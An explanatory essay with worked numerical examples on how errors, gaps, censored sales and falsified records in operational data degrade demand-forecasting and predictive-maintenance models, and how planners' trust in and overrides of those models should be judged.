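# How poor data makes planning models unreliable and leads operators to distrust them

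## How planning models use records, and what operators do with the results

A planning model is a computer program that predicts something an organisation has to prepare for, such as next month's demand for a product, the hour a shipment will reach the dock, or the week an engine is likely to fail. Shops, factories, hospitals, carriers and armed forces use these predictions to decide what to buy and when to take a machine out of service. Many of the models learn from operational records, which are the sales, stock counts, delivery scans, repair logs and sensor readings from ordinary work. Few of the people who make the entries have a model in mind. Some entries are wrong, some are missing, and a few are deliberately false. Bad records can make the predictions worse. They can also lead people to stop using the predictions, which is a separate effect because people may abandon a good model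 or keep using a poor one.

The main uses of planning models in logistics include demand forecasts, which estimate how many units people will want over a coming period, and arrival-time estimates, which predict when a truck, ship or purchase order will arrive. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a joint statement by 42 researchers, practitioners and technology leaders, mentions a model from the software company Resilinc that predicts late purchase orders so that firms can reroute carriers in time.

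Predictive maintenance, the remaining use, means servicing equipment when data suggest that it will soon fail. *Military Readiness* (2022), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a tyre as an example. Reactive maintenance means replacing the tyre after it fails, perhaps at speed, damaging the suspension and possibly injuring people. Preventive maintenance means replacing it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance means using sensor readings and historical data to replace it before it fails, but not wastefully early.

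### One seal in a spare-parts depot

A spare parts depot illustrates the whole chain from event to decision under hard conditions. *OR in Spare Parts Management* (Hu, Boylan and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field's mathematical methods, lists what makes such stock difficult to manage. Demand is intermittent, with long runs of zeros between occasional requests. Even companies of moderate size carry thousands of different items, and they try to keep only a few of each because parts go obsolete. Demand also depends on other equipment, since nobody needs a spare until the matching part fails or wears out. The depot has to decide which items to stock, when to reorder them and how many to order.

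Suppose a hydraulic seal on a loader fails. The failure is the event. A mechanic draws a new seal, and the storekeeper creates a record by entering the part number, quantity and date. After some years, an analyst collects these records and uses them as training data for a model. The model predicts a target, in this case the number of seals the depot will need next quarter, from features, which are inputs such as the month or the number of loaders in service. A label is a target that is a category, such as "failed". To fit the model, a procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. The analyst then hopes that the relation between features and target will hold for quarters that are not in the records.

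Say the model predicts 4 seals. A prediction is not yet an order, so a rule has to turn it into one. A common choice is the order-up-to rule, which tops the stock up to a set level:

order = forecast + safety reserve − stock on the shelf − stock already on order

With a reserve of 2, one seal on the shelf and two on the way, the rule proposes an order of 4 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 3. The planner knows that half the loaders will move to another site next month, so she cuts the order to 1. Her change is an override, a term that also covers rejecting a proposal outright. *Spare parts management* (Boylan and Syntetos, 2010) includes work on this step in its review of forecasting research, under the name judgemental adjustment. In maintenance, the process ends with a work instruction instead of an order, and the mechanic may or may not carry it out. GAO, citing the Defense Department's inspector general,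 says predictive maintenance depends partly on maintainers' willingness to act on prompts.

The rule that turns a forecast into an order may cancel an error in the forecast or enlarge it. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* gives the example of a supplier who ships in boxes of 24. Forecasts of 63.5 and 65.3 units both require three boxes. Forecasts of 71 and 73 are about as close together, but the first requires three boxes and the second requires four. Since a loss of forecast accuracy does not lead to bad orders at any fixed rate, anyone assessing how poor data affected a depot has to measure both the forecast errors and the order errors.

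Orders based on a model's output also affect the records it later uses, because they determine what is in stock and therefore what the storekeeper can record. If the bin is empty, a mechanic who wanted three seals leaves with none, and the log for that day shows zero. This is called censored demand, meaning demand that is known only up to the stock available. Similarly, a mechanic who replaces a bearing early on a model's advice will usually never find out whether it was about to fail. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* describes a similar problem in medicine, where doctors often learn whether an alarm was right only if someone follows it up, for instance with a biopsy, and may therefore adopt poor systems or reject accurate ones.

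### Noisy, missing and manipulated data

Noisy data are records that differ from the truth. A storekeeper who mistypes quantities makes errors in both directions, and over many entries some of them offset each other. A driver who always scans the parcel at the depot gate, twenty minutes before unloading, makes errors in one direction, which more entries will not average out. The effect of an error also depends on which column it is in. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes feature accuracy, which concerns the model's inputs, from target accuracy, which concerns what it predicts. In the depot, a wrong count of loaders is a feature error and a wrong count of seals used is a target error.

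Missing data are values that were never recorded, were lost, or were replaced by a placeholder. If a temperature sensor on a refrigerated trailer fails for a week, the log has either a gap or a placeholder such as "unknown" or −1. Budach and colleagues count the placeholder as missing data too, since it carries no information about the trailer. In their experiments, they chose placeholders outside each feature's normal range so that they could not be confused with real values. Operational software does not always do this, and −1 is a plausible temperature for a refrigerated trailer. Censored demand is even harder to spot because the log has no gap, only a zero that looks like a day with no demand.

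Manipulated data are records that someone has deliberately falsified. For example, a supplier with access to a shared delivery log might record late arrivals as punctual so that the buyer's model predicts short delays and the buyer keeps ordering. This is data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is a narrower form of poisoning in which the model predicts normally unless the input contains a chosen pattern, such as a particular carrier code. Many records are falsified for reasons unrelated to models. A mechanic who signs for an inspection he skipped probably wants to go home, but his false entry is no less harmful to a model that later learns from it.

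### Where the fault enters, and when the world changes instead

The same fault in the data does different harm when a model is being fitted than when it is being used. Budach and colleagues therefore ran their experiments in three versions, damaging the training data, the data given to the finished model, or both.

If the depot's history is wrong, the error is built into the model. Every prediction may suffer, including those for weeks in which the storekeeper made no mistake, until someone corrects the history and fits the model again. If the history is right but this morning's count of loaders is wrong, only today's prediction is bad, and correcting the count fixes it. The same fault in both places can be harmless. If a sensor has always read five degrees too high, a model fitted to its readings already allows for the error, and predictions may get worse when a technician recalibrates the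 sensor.

Drift is a change in the world after training that makes the relation the model learned out of date. If the depot replaces its hydraulic loaders with electric ones, the forecast for seals will be wrong even though every old record and new entry is accurate. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* warns that models can degrade "silently" in this way, so firms need continuous monitoring and a named person who answers for the model. A planner who receives an absurd proposal can seldom tell from the proposal whether the cause is errors in the historical records, a wrong current entry or drift. The remedies differ. Cleaning ten years of history does not correct a count that somebody got wrong this morning, and it does little for a model trained on loaders the depot no longer uses.

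### Systems that only read records

Rule-based systems turn records into instructions by applying conditions that people wrote, such as "if fewer than five are left, order ten", without learning anything from data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding reading of the EU's AI Act, draw a related line: the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and excludes those that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". That line does not quite fit here, because the Commission counts some expert systems as AI although specialists wrote their knowledge in by hand, and excludes some systems that use linear or logistic regression, which do fit numbers to data. The effect of bad records depends on whether the relation between input and output came from the records or from a person. A "predictive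 maintenance" system could be of either kind, since GAO notes that the practice does not always require machine learning.

GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes one of the best-documented cases of bad records and distrustful users, which concerns a rule applied by ALIS, the F-35 fighter's central logistics system. Certain parts of the aircraft have electronic records that track, among other things, how much life each part has left. F-35 policy requires ALIS to hold all of these records before an aircraft is clear to fly. When a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS flags the aircraft for grounding, often when maintainers know that the part is safe and correctly installed. Squadron leaders then decide whether to fly anyway. Users at all five bases GAO visited kept their own tallies outside the system, partly because they did not always trust its data.

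ALIS is good evidence of how people respond to a system with bad records, but it does not show how bad records damage a learned model, because its false alarms did not come from a model trained on bad data. A missing record in ALIS raises a false alarm about one aircraft, which ends when someone supplies the record. A wrong entry in training data changes the model's parameters, so it may alter predictions even for parts and sites whose own records are perfect, and correcting the entry does not change the predictions until someone refits the model.

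### Trust, reliance and overrides

Researchers distinguish between trusting a system and relying on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. For planning models, trust is a person's belief that she can depend on the output, and reliance is what she does with it, regardless of what she says she believes.

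Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. A planner with 4,000 order lines to approve before noon will accept nearly all of them, even if she tells an interviewer that the forecasts are rubbish. Because override logs measure reliance and questionnaires measure trust, neither can safely replace the other.

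Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put reliance into a formula. Write y_H for the person's own judgement, y_AI for the model's recommendation and a for the final decision. The reliance level is

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H),

the probability that the person goes with the model, given that the two differ. Cases of agreement drop out because they reveal nothing about whom the person followed. Guo and colleagues then compare γ with the level that a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose with the same information. Below that level the person under-relies on the model, and above it she over-relies.

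Suppose a planner and a model disagree about 100 orders, exactly one of them is right about each, and the model is right about 70. If the planner can't tell which 70, she does best to follow the model every time, and she gets 70 orders right. If she instead follows it on 70 orders chosen at random and overrides it on the other 30, she gets 58 right on average, 49 by following and 9 by overriding. But if she hears about fleet moves and staff changes that the model has no access to, and can use that information to pick out the right 30 to override, she gets all 100. An override rate of 30 percent can therefore reflect either quite bad or perfect judgement. For this reason, Guo and colleagues calculate separately the loss from following a model too often or too seldom and the loss from choosing the wrong occasions to follow it.

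If faulty records leave the model right in only 40 of the 100 cases, a planner who cannot tell which cases it gets right should ignore it altogether. Low reliance on a model is a mistake only if the model is better than what the person would otherwise use, such as an experienced planner's estimate, last year's figure or a fixed service interval. Algorithm aversion means avoiding a model's advice even when it is better than the alternative, often after seeing the model err. An observer who sees planners reject forecasts therefore cannot tell whether they are showing aversion or good sense without checking the forecasts against the planners' own numbers.

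### Which evidence bears on which link

Theorists assume a certain kind of error in the records and derive its effect on the fitted model. Experimenters damage data on purpose and measure the effect on both the fitted model and its predictions. Because they have the clean values, they can attribute any loss of accuracy to the damage. But the damage is artificial. Budach and colleagues made values missing completely at random, whereas a real sensor may well fail just when the machine is under strain. Attack experiments test the same steps, but with an attacker who chooses which records to alter. Auditors examine real records, and sometimes a model in service, usually without the correct values for comparison.

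Evidence on how people act on a model's proposals comes from laboratory experiments and field data. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls how often the model errs and can measure how well people do without it, so the study can distinguish an aversion to models from a sensible decision to reject a poor one. However, the participants are seldom planners, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Field data on overrides come from people who do the job. If a company has kept the original forecast, the planner's change and the eventual demand, researchers can work out whether the model or the planner was closer, but not why the planner made the change.

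To learn why operators ignore a model's output, one has to ask them. The Cipher Brief, a security-news site, quotes a passage in which Navy officials told GAO that a ship's crew did not act on predictive-maintenance prompts, partly because of incorrect algorithms. This account links faulty output to the crew's refusal to act, but it doesn't show whether following the prompts would have been better.

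## What theory says errors and gaps in data do to a model

Suppose the depot forecasts demand for seals in the simplest way, by averaging the weekly totals in its log. The storekeeper's random errors partly offset each other in the average, and so do the ups and downs of demand itself. For independent weeks,

variance of the average = variance of one week's total / n,

where n is the number of weeks and variance is the mean squared distance from the centre. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in seals. If single weeks scatter with a standard deviation of 20 seals, an average over 16 weeks is typically off by 5, and an average over 1,600 weeks by 0.5.

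Now suppose mechanics take 5 percent of the seals without signing for them. True demand averages 100 a week, but the log averages 95. This error stays at 5 seals however many weeks are logged, while the random error shrinks from about 5 seals after 16 weeks to about 0.5 after 1,600. With more data, the planner's estimate therefore settles near 95 instead of 100.

In a model that predicts from features, random errors in the target make the learned relation less certain but don't bias it, whereas errors correlated with a feature become part of the relation. If only drivers at one site scan parcels at the gate, and this makes their recorded times twenty minutes too short, the model learns that the site is twenty minutes quicker than the others.

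Even purely random errors do some lasting harm, because planners need to know the spread of demand as well as its average. If true weekly demand has a standard deviation of 15 and the recording errors have a standard deviation of 8, the variances add (225 + 64 = 289), so recorded demand has a standard deviation of 17. A safety reserve set in proportion to that figure will be 13 percent too large, and collecting more records with errors of the same size will not correct the excess.

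### Errors in a feature weaken what the model learns from it

A carrier wants to predict how long trucks take to unload. Each extra tonne truly adds 5 minutes. True loads have a standard deviation of 4 tonnes, and the clerk's entries miss the true load by random errors with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. The analyst fits a straight line by least squares, the usual method, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared errors. Its slope is

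slope = covariance of recorded load and time / variance of recorded load,

where covariance measures how far two quantities move together. The clerk's errors have nothing to do with unloading times, so they add nothing to the top of the fraction, which is 5 × 16 = 80. They do add to the bottom, which becomes 16 + 4 = 20. The slope is therefore 80/20 = 4 minutes per tonne. In general,

learned slope = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(error)),

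and the fraction, here 0.8, is the attenuation factor. It doesn't contain n, so ten times as many trucks would give the same 4 minutes with more precision.

Recording errors are part of the reason some entries are far from the average. Trucks that the clerk records at 10 tonnes above average are actually only about 8 tonnes above it. They take 40 extra minutes, which the model divides by the 10 recorded tonnes, so it estimates 4 minutes per tonne when the true figure is about 5.

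Most of the literature on this effect is medical, where the feature is a health risk measured in patients, but the algebra is the same for trucks. *Regression dilution bias* calls the factor the reliability ratio and says it applies only when the errors are unrelated to the true values and to any errors in the target, and carry no information of their own about the target. For logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes such as failure, the factor is only an approximation. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the approximation holds when the feature's effect is small to moderate or the errors are small.

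A model with a weakened slope can still predict well. As with the sensor that always reads five degrees too high, the fitted model already accounts for the clerk's errors, and 4 minutes per recorded tonne is the best slope for as long as those errors continue. It is no longer the best when the quality of the entries differs between fitting and use. The table gives the typical remaining error for each combination of entry quality in fitting and in use, leaving aside other causes of delay.

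| Loads used to fit the model | Loads entered in use | Learned slope (minutes per tonne) | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With errors | With errors | 4 | 8.9 |
| Exact | With errors | 5 | 10.0 |
| With errors | Exact | 4 | 4.0 |
| Exact | Exact | 5 | 0 |

A model fitted on accurately weighed trucks, then used at a site where the clerk enters weights carelessly, predicts worse than a model fitted on the careless entries. If that site buys an accurate weighbridge but keeps the model fitted on the careless entries, its predictions improve, but heavy trucks will now consistently take longer than predicted, and the dock crew may well notice. Refitting the model on the accurate weights removes this remaining error.

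The damage is harder to foresee when a model has several features. Suppose the carrier also counts pallets, without error. The count has a standard deviation of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the load, and has no effect of its own on unloading time. A model with both features learns 3.75 minutes per tonne and about 0.6 minutes per pallet. It attributes some of the load's effect to the pallet count because the count helps to estimate the true load when the recorded load is wrong. If the carrier then moves to fewer, larger pallets, the model will predict quicker unloading even though the loads are the same. *Random measurement error* stresses that in such cases a learned effect may be too weak, too strong or unchanged, depending on how the variables are related. Anyone who treats the fitted numbers as causal effects can therefore go wrong even if the predictions are decent.

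*A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* points out that random errors also make curved relationships look straighter. This matters for equipment, since wear often rises steeply past some temperature or load. If a squared term describes the curve and both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution, an attenuation factor of 0.8 leaves only 0.8² = 64 percent of the curvature. The model will then tend to predict too little wear at the extremes. Errors that depend on the true value or on the outcome can bias the result in any direction, so correcting for them requires knowing how they arose.

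### When failures are rare, a few false labels can outnumber the real ones

A workshop has records for 10,000 part-months, each covering one part for one month. In 100 of them the part truly failed. The mechanics recorded 90 of these failures and missed 10. They also wrongly recorded a failure in 198 of the 9,900 healthy part-months, or 2 percent. Perhaps they replaced a part as a precaution and picked the failure code because it was first on the list.

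Only 208 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so a data manager could truthfully report that the labels are 98 percent accurate. But the log contains 90 real failures and 198 false ones, so only 31 percent of the recorded failures are real. The share is this low because real failures are rare. If half of the part-months had ended in failure, the same error rates would have produced 4,500 real failures and 100 false ones in the log, and 98 percent of the recorded failures would have been real.

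A model fitted to these labels estimates the chance that a mechanic will record a failure. For a part with a true failure risk of p, this chance is

0.9p + 0.02(1 − p).

A part with a true risk of 10 percent gets a score of 10.8 percent, and a part with a true risk of 0.1 percent gets 2.1 percent. The first part is a hundred times as likely to fail, but its score is only about five times as high. No part can score below 2 percent. If the workshop replaces any part with a predicted risk above 2 percent, the mechanics will receive instructions to replace every part, and they will have good reason to doubt those instructions.

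The order of the scores is still correct, so a workshop that inspects the 50 highest-scoring parts loses little, provided it has enough records. If the workshop knows both error rates, it can recover the true risk by subtracting 0.02 from the score and dividing by 0.88. Both methods depend on the error rates being the same for every part. If most of the 198 false failures are instead precautionary replacements at the annual service, the model learns to predict the service calendar, and parts due for service rise to the top of the list whether or not they are about to fail.

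False labels also limit how good any model can look. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, work with the Bayes error rate, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with the given features. If someone replaces a share ρ of the labels with labels drawn at random from C equally likely classes, the rate R rises to

R + ρ(1 − 1/C − R).

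With two classes, a starting rate of 1 percent and a tenth of the labels replaced, the error floor becomes 1 + 0.1 × (50 − 1) = 5.9 percent. No model can then meet a manager's demand for 97 percent accuracy on such labels. Renggli and colleagues say they often see projects with unreachable targets like this, and they built a tool to estimate the floor before a firm spends money on modelling. Their simple formula assumes labelling errors are spread evenly, but people mislabel hard cases more often, so they also derive a version without that assumption.

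Label errors can raise the lowest error rate a model can reach without making its decisions worse. With two classes and evenly spread errors, the best rule for sorting parts into "will fail" and "will not" is the same as it would be with correct labels. Its score drops because some of its correct predictions are checked against wrong labels and counted as mistakes.

### Why a value is missing matters more than how many are

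Statisticians sort missing data into three types, following Donald Rubin. Values are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap does not depend on any of the data. They are missing at random, a rather misleading name, if the chance of a gap depends only on values the log contains. They are missing not at random if it depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for the rest of the log.

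Suppose a truck engine runs for 1,000 hours: 800 under light load at 80 degrees, 100 under heavy load at 100 degrees, and 100 under heavy load at 120 degrees. Its true average temperature is 86 degrees. The log has the load for every hour but is missing 100 of the hourly temperature readings. There are three possible causes. The radio link may drop readings regardless of what the engine is doing, it may drop half of the readings under heavy load, or the sensor may cut out above 110 degrees. An analyst can average the remaining readings, or can first fill each gap with the average of the remaining readings at the same load and then average the full set.

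| Cause of the 100 gaps | Type | Average of what is left | Average after filling by load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio drops readings anywhere | Completely at random | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Radio drops half of the readings under heavy load | At random, given the load | 83.3 | 86.0 |
| Sensor cuts out above 110 degrees | Not at random | 82.2 | 84.0 |

Filling the gaps corrects the average when load explains them, but not when heat causes them, because the remaining heavy-load readings then all come from the cooler hours. In both cases the log has 100 gaps, all under heavy load. An engine that never gets hotter than 100 degrees could also produce a log with only 100-degree readings under heavy load, so the analyst cannot tell from the data whether load or heat explains the gaps. She needs to know how the sensor behaves, which a technician can probably tell her.

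The simplest way to handle gaps in the data for a model that predicts failures from temperature is to delete every row with a missing value. If the gaps occur completely at random, this only makes the model's estimates less precise. If the sensor cuts out above 110 degrees, the relation learned from the remaining rows can still be correct up to that temperature. But the model has no data above 110 degrees, so it has to extrapolate in the range where failures are most likely.

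Deletion does more damage when gaps are correlated with the target. Suppose 100 engines fail in 10,000 engine-weeks, and in 60 of the 100 failures the sensor is destroyed before it sends that week's reading. Deleting the incomplete rows leaves 40 failures in 9,940 weeks, so the model learns a failure rate of 0.4 percent instead of 1 percent. The lost readings can still count as missing at random in Rubin's sense, because the log records which engines failed, so meeting that condition isn't enough to make deletion safe.

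Filling gaps with estimates, called imputation, helps most when the other columns predict the missing value well and also explain why it is missing. It can even preserve a slope that random errors would have weakened. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study in which people without a radon measurement were given the average for their area. If the averages are exact and people vary equally within each area, a straight-line fit keeps the right slope. Similarly, if a carrier enters each customer's exact average load for trucks it did not weigh, the model can still learn 5 minutes per tonne, though individual predictions will be rougher than with real weights. Statisticians call this Berkson error, in which the true value varies around the entered one, while the clerk's case is an example of classical error, in which the entry varies around the true load.

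Imputed values vary too little. If the analyst fills half of the heavy-load temperatures with their average of 110 degrees, their standard deviation falls from 10 degrees to about 7, and an alarm limit based on that spread will be too tight. A common remedy is multiple imputation, in which the analyst draws several plausible values for each gap, fits the model to each version of the data and uses the differences between the results to estimate the uncertainty.

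### When the pattern of gaps changes after deployment

A gap in the data can help a model predict failure. Suppose failing machines often stop sending data because vibration shakes their sensor plugs loose. Of 10,000 part-months, 500 have a gap, and 40 of those end in failure, a rate of 8 percent. The other 9,500 include 60 failures, a rate of 0.6 percent. A model that has gaps as an input will correctly predict a higher risk of failure for part-months with a gap.

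Then the depot's wireless network breaks down and wipes out the readings for 2,000 part-months, with the losses determined only by the machines' position in the yard. The model predicts 160 failures among them, and about 20 occur. The predictions are wrong because the process that produces gaps has changed, even though the machines are the same and the model's relation between vibration and failure still holds. An improvement can do similar harm. If a technician fits tighter plugs, failing machines will no longer lose their signal, and the model will no longer have a warning sign it used to rely on.

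The closest research comes from hospitals, where staff measure some patients more often than others. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) cautions that a model that works on new patients may fail under new measurement practices, and recommends testing for both. It leaves open how well a model can adapt to a new site with little local data. The analogy with machines is good because inspectors, like nurses, measure more often when they are worried.

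A related problem arises when people record a feature only in selected cases. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) observes that users of a clinical prediction model implicitly assume that its features will be available for their patients. In a workshop, mechanics might measure vibration only on the minority of machines that already sound wrong. A model fitted to those machines may predict poorly for the quiet ones, most of which won't have a vibration reading at all.

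### Sales records hide the demand that nobody could serve

Suppose daily demand for a part is equally likely to be 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140 units, so that it averages 100. The depot starts each day with 100 units. On the three busiest kinds of day it sells 100, and recorded sales average

(60 + 80 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 5 = 88.

Sales also vary less than demand, with a standard deviation of 16 compared with 28. A planner who calculates a safety reserve from sales will therefore add too small a reserve to too low a forecast.

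Deleting the days on which customers left without buying what they wanted makes the problem worse, because those are the busy days. The remaining days average 80.

Waiting for more records does not solve the problem either. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, study the newsvendor problem, in which a seller chooses a stock level before knowing demand and pays for both leftovers and shortages. They show that if past stock never exceeded some level below the highest possible demand, more records of the same kind cannot remove the risk of a costly mistake, because very different demand patterns would have produced the same sales. In the depot, demand on the two busiest kinds of day could have been 120 and 140, or 400 and 900. With 100 units on the shelf, the log would show sales of 100 on those days in either case. A rise in demand can go unnoticed for the same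 reason. *Learning When to Restart* (2025), which studies demand that changes over time, adapts its method of detecting changes because sales reveal nothing about demand above the order level.

The loss grows if the planner uses the recorded average to set the next stock level. With 88 units in stock, sales average (60 + 80 + 88 + 88 + 88) / 5 = 80.8. Restocking to 80.8 gives average sales of 76.5, and restocking to 76.5 gives 73.2. Once stock is below 80, the depot sells 60 on one day in five and sells out on the other four, so

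next stock = 12 + 0.8 × current stock.

Each round moves the stock a fifth of the remaining distance to 60. After sixteen rounds the stock is within one unit of 60, and the depot is turning away about 40 percent of demand, although demand has not changed.

This example assumes that each round is long enough for the average to settle, that the planner uses only the latest round, and that she adds no reserve. If she adds a fixed reserve of 20 units to average sales, stock stops falling at about 113 units, where recorded sales average 93. The forecast is then stable but still too low.

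The ordering rule matters too. In the newsvendor problem, the best order is the critical quantile, the level that demand stays at or below with probability

cost of a missing unit / (cost of a missing unit + cost of a leftover unit).

If a missing unit costs 4 and a leftover unit costs 1, the best stock is the level that covers demand 80% of the time, which here is 120. A planner who starts at 120 and applies this rule to a long sales record gets 120 again, so her order does not steadily decline. But a planner who starts at 100 gets 100 and never learns that she should order more, because recorded sales cannot exceed what was on the shelf. A short run of low demand may also lower the order, and if she then uses only the new records, the rule cannot raise it again.

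Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated this kind of loop over 365 days with exponential smoothing, a standard method that forecasts from past values and gives recent ones more weight. Each day's stock level came from the forecast, and the forecast came from the sales that the stock allowed. Once a stockout occurred, stock levels fell systematically and lost sales piled up. The bias was smaller when the simulated firm aimed for a higher service level, meaning a greater chance of not running out that day. This fits the arithmetic above, since less demand goes unrecorded when shelves are fuller. Pedregal and Trapero add that the collapse is not realistic, because any stock manager would correct the forecasts by hand. If they are right, managers at a real depot with this fault would make many sound upward overrides long before the shelves were empty.

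Maintenance records can produce the same loop. For example, a workshop might have bearings that would last 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140 weeks, and replace every survivor at 100. If it logs each replacement as the end of the bearing's life, the average life comes out at 88 weeks. If a manager then shortens the interval to 88 weeks, the average falls to 80.8. As the manager keeps shortening the interval to match the average, the workshop scraps more and more healthy bearings.

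### The spiral-down effect in airline bookings

The best-known theory of such loops concerns airline seats. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, showed how wrong assumptions about customers can make revenues and sales of expensive tickets fall systematically. An airline sells the same seats at a high and a low fare, and reserves some of them for high-fare customers. To choose the number, it uses Littlewood's rule, which reserves enough seats to cover high-fare demand with probability

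1 − low fare / high fare.

The rule requires an estimate of high-fare demand, which the airline takes from past high-fare sales. But some customers who would pay the high fare buy a cheap seat when one is available. If the airline reserves too few seats for sale at the high fare, more of these customers buy cheap ones, so high-fare sales fall, and the airline lowers its estimate and reserves even fewer seats for the next flight.

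Eijken (2009) gives a small example in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a student thesis that restates the 2006 results. A plane has 60 seats, and 50 customers want to fly. All of them would pay 400, but they pay 100 if they can. The airline first reserves all 60 seats for the high fare and earns 20,000. Because it sold 50 high-fare seats, it reserves only 50 for the second flight. Ten customers then buy at the low fare, and revenue drops to 17,000. By flight 257, everyone pays the low fare and the airline earns 5,000.

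The result holds only if high-fare sales depend on how many seats the airline reserves, while its model treats high-fare demand as fixed. The airline must also keep updating its estimate from those sales and acting on it. The theory does not assume careless statistics, since the forecasting methods would give the right answer if the model of customers were correct. Even under these assumptions, the reserve does not always fall. In Eijken's example it falls because there are fewer customers than seats. It stays the same when the numbers are equal and rises when there are more customers than seats.

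In an earlier conference paper, *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a plane with 100 seats for which the best reserve was 95. Used once, the airline's slightly wrong model would have reserved 70, a moderate mistake. When the airline kept updating the reserve from its sales, the reserve started at 100 in all ten simulated runs and spiralled down towards the worst possible value.

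The depot's loop resembles this one but has a different cause. The depot's records are misleading because they leave out unmet demand, and its customers have nothing to switch to. Eijken's airline observes every customer, including any it turns away, but its records are still misleading because customers switch between fares. Eren and Maglaras (2010), in *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy*, identify both the misreading of sold-out days and the feedback from decisions to data as issues behind the spiral. They point out that if an airline sells all 50 seats it had for high-fare customers, demand was at least 50, so treating it as exactly 50 leads to an underestimate.

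### What it takes to recover the hidden demand

The standard correction uses "at least" in this way. Suppose the depot stocks 100 units on half of its days and 140 on the other half, and records whenever it turns someone away. Ten typical days then include two with demand of 60, two with 80, two with 100, one with 120, one with 140, and two on which the storekeeper knows only that demand exceeded 100. On the days with 140 units in stock, demand above 100 is split evenly between 120 and 140. The analyst divides the two uncertain days the same way and recovers the true pattern, with an average of 100. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which statisticians developed for survival times, does this step by step for any mixture of stock levels.

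Every part of this example needs something that many depots lack. First, the storekeeper must know whether a day that ended with an empty shelf left anyone unserved. Eren and Maglaras note that several methods with proofs of convergence assume this knowledge, and that this requirement can be hard to meet in practice. Without it, these methods settle one unit below the best level, which is a small loss for most purposes. A firm that records only daily sales totals, and not stock levels, is much worse off because it can't tell which days ended with an empty shelf.

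Second, some days must have enough stock to reveal the demand in question. Kumar and Mouchtaki measured the value of such days by a policy's worst-case regret, which is the largest average extra cost it could incur under any demand pattern, compared with an order based on full knowledge. With 50 records and the Kaplan–Meier method, replacing one ordinary record with one from a day of deliberately high stock cut the worst-case regret by about 23.5 percent, and replacing five cut it by about 61 percent. These figures apply to the worst demand pattern, so the gain in an ordinary depot may be smaller. Stock on the high-stock days must also cover the largest demand that could occur, which is cheap for seals but expensive for engines.

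The third requirement is easy to overlook. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (van der Haar, Willems and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct the training of a wide range of models, including neural networks, when the firm knows its past stock levels. The method assumes that demand and stock are independent once the features are taken into account. This fails if customers react to the stock, for example if mechanics who hear that the bin is nearly empty don't walk over. It also fails if the planner raised the stock because of a phone call about an upcoming exercise that no feature captures. In such cases, no algorithm can determine the demand pattern from the records without further assumptions.

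### A test on the same records can miss the fault

Analysts usually test a model by fitting it to part of the records and comparing its predictions with the rest. This reveals when a model has memorised its training data, but not when the held-back records share a fault with that data.

Take the depot with 100 units in stock and compare two forecasts, 88 and 100. The second is the true average demand.

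| Forecast | Average error against recorded sales | Typical error against recorded sales | Average error against true demand | Typical error against true demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0 | 16.0 | −12 | 30.7 |
| 100 | +12 | 20.0 | 0 | 28.3 |

Measured against the sales log, the forecast of 88 has no bias and a smaller typical error than the correct forecast, so an analyst who follows the test will choose the wrong one. A planner who complains that the chosen forecast is always too low will appear to be mistaken when her complaint is checked against the same log.

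The test scores improve as the depot gets worse. In each row below, the forecast is the average of recorded sales at that stock level, and the planner uses that forecast as the next stock level.

| Stock | Forecast | Typical error against recorded sales | Average demand turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| 88 | 80.8 | 10.9 | 19.2 |
| 80.8 | 76.5 | 8.2 | 23.5 |
| 76.5 | 73.2 | 6.6 | 26.8 |
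| 60 | 60 | 0 | 40.0 |

With a stock of 60, the depot sells out every day, and the forecast is perfect by the only available measure even though two in five customers leave with nothing.

False labels distort a test in a similar way. A model that identified exactly the 100 real failures in the workshop's 10,000 part-months would appear to find only 90 of the 288 recorded failures, or 31 percent, and to raise 10 false alarms. A model that also predicted the precautionary replacements at the annual service would score higher but be less useful. A test can also miss a change in the pattern of gaps, for example when the held-back rows date from before the wireless network broke down. Random errors in the target do less harm. They make every model look worse by about the same amount, so with enough records the better model still scores higher.

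Finding a shared fault requires comparing the model with values that come through a different process. The carrier can weigh a sample of trucks on an accurate scale, and the workshop can strip down fifty parts that the log lists as failed. The depot can stock 140 units on some days, chosen at random so that they are no busier on average than the rest. Sales on those days will average about 100 and show that the forecast of 88 is too low. Because demand varies so much, the depot needs about 23 such days before a gap of 12 units exceeds twice the standard error of average sales.

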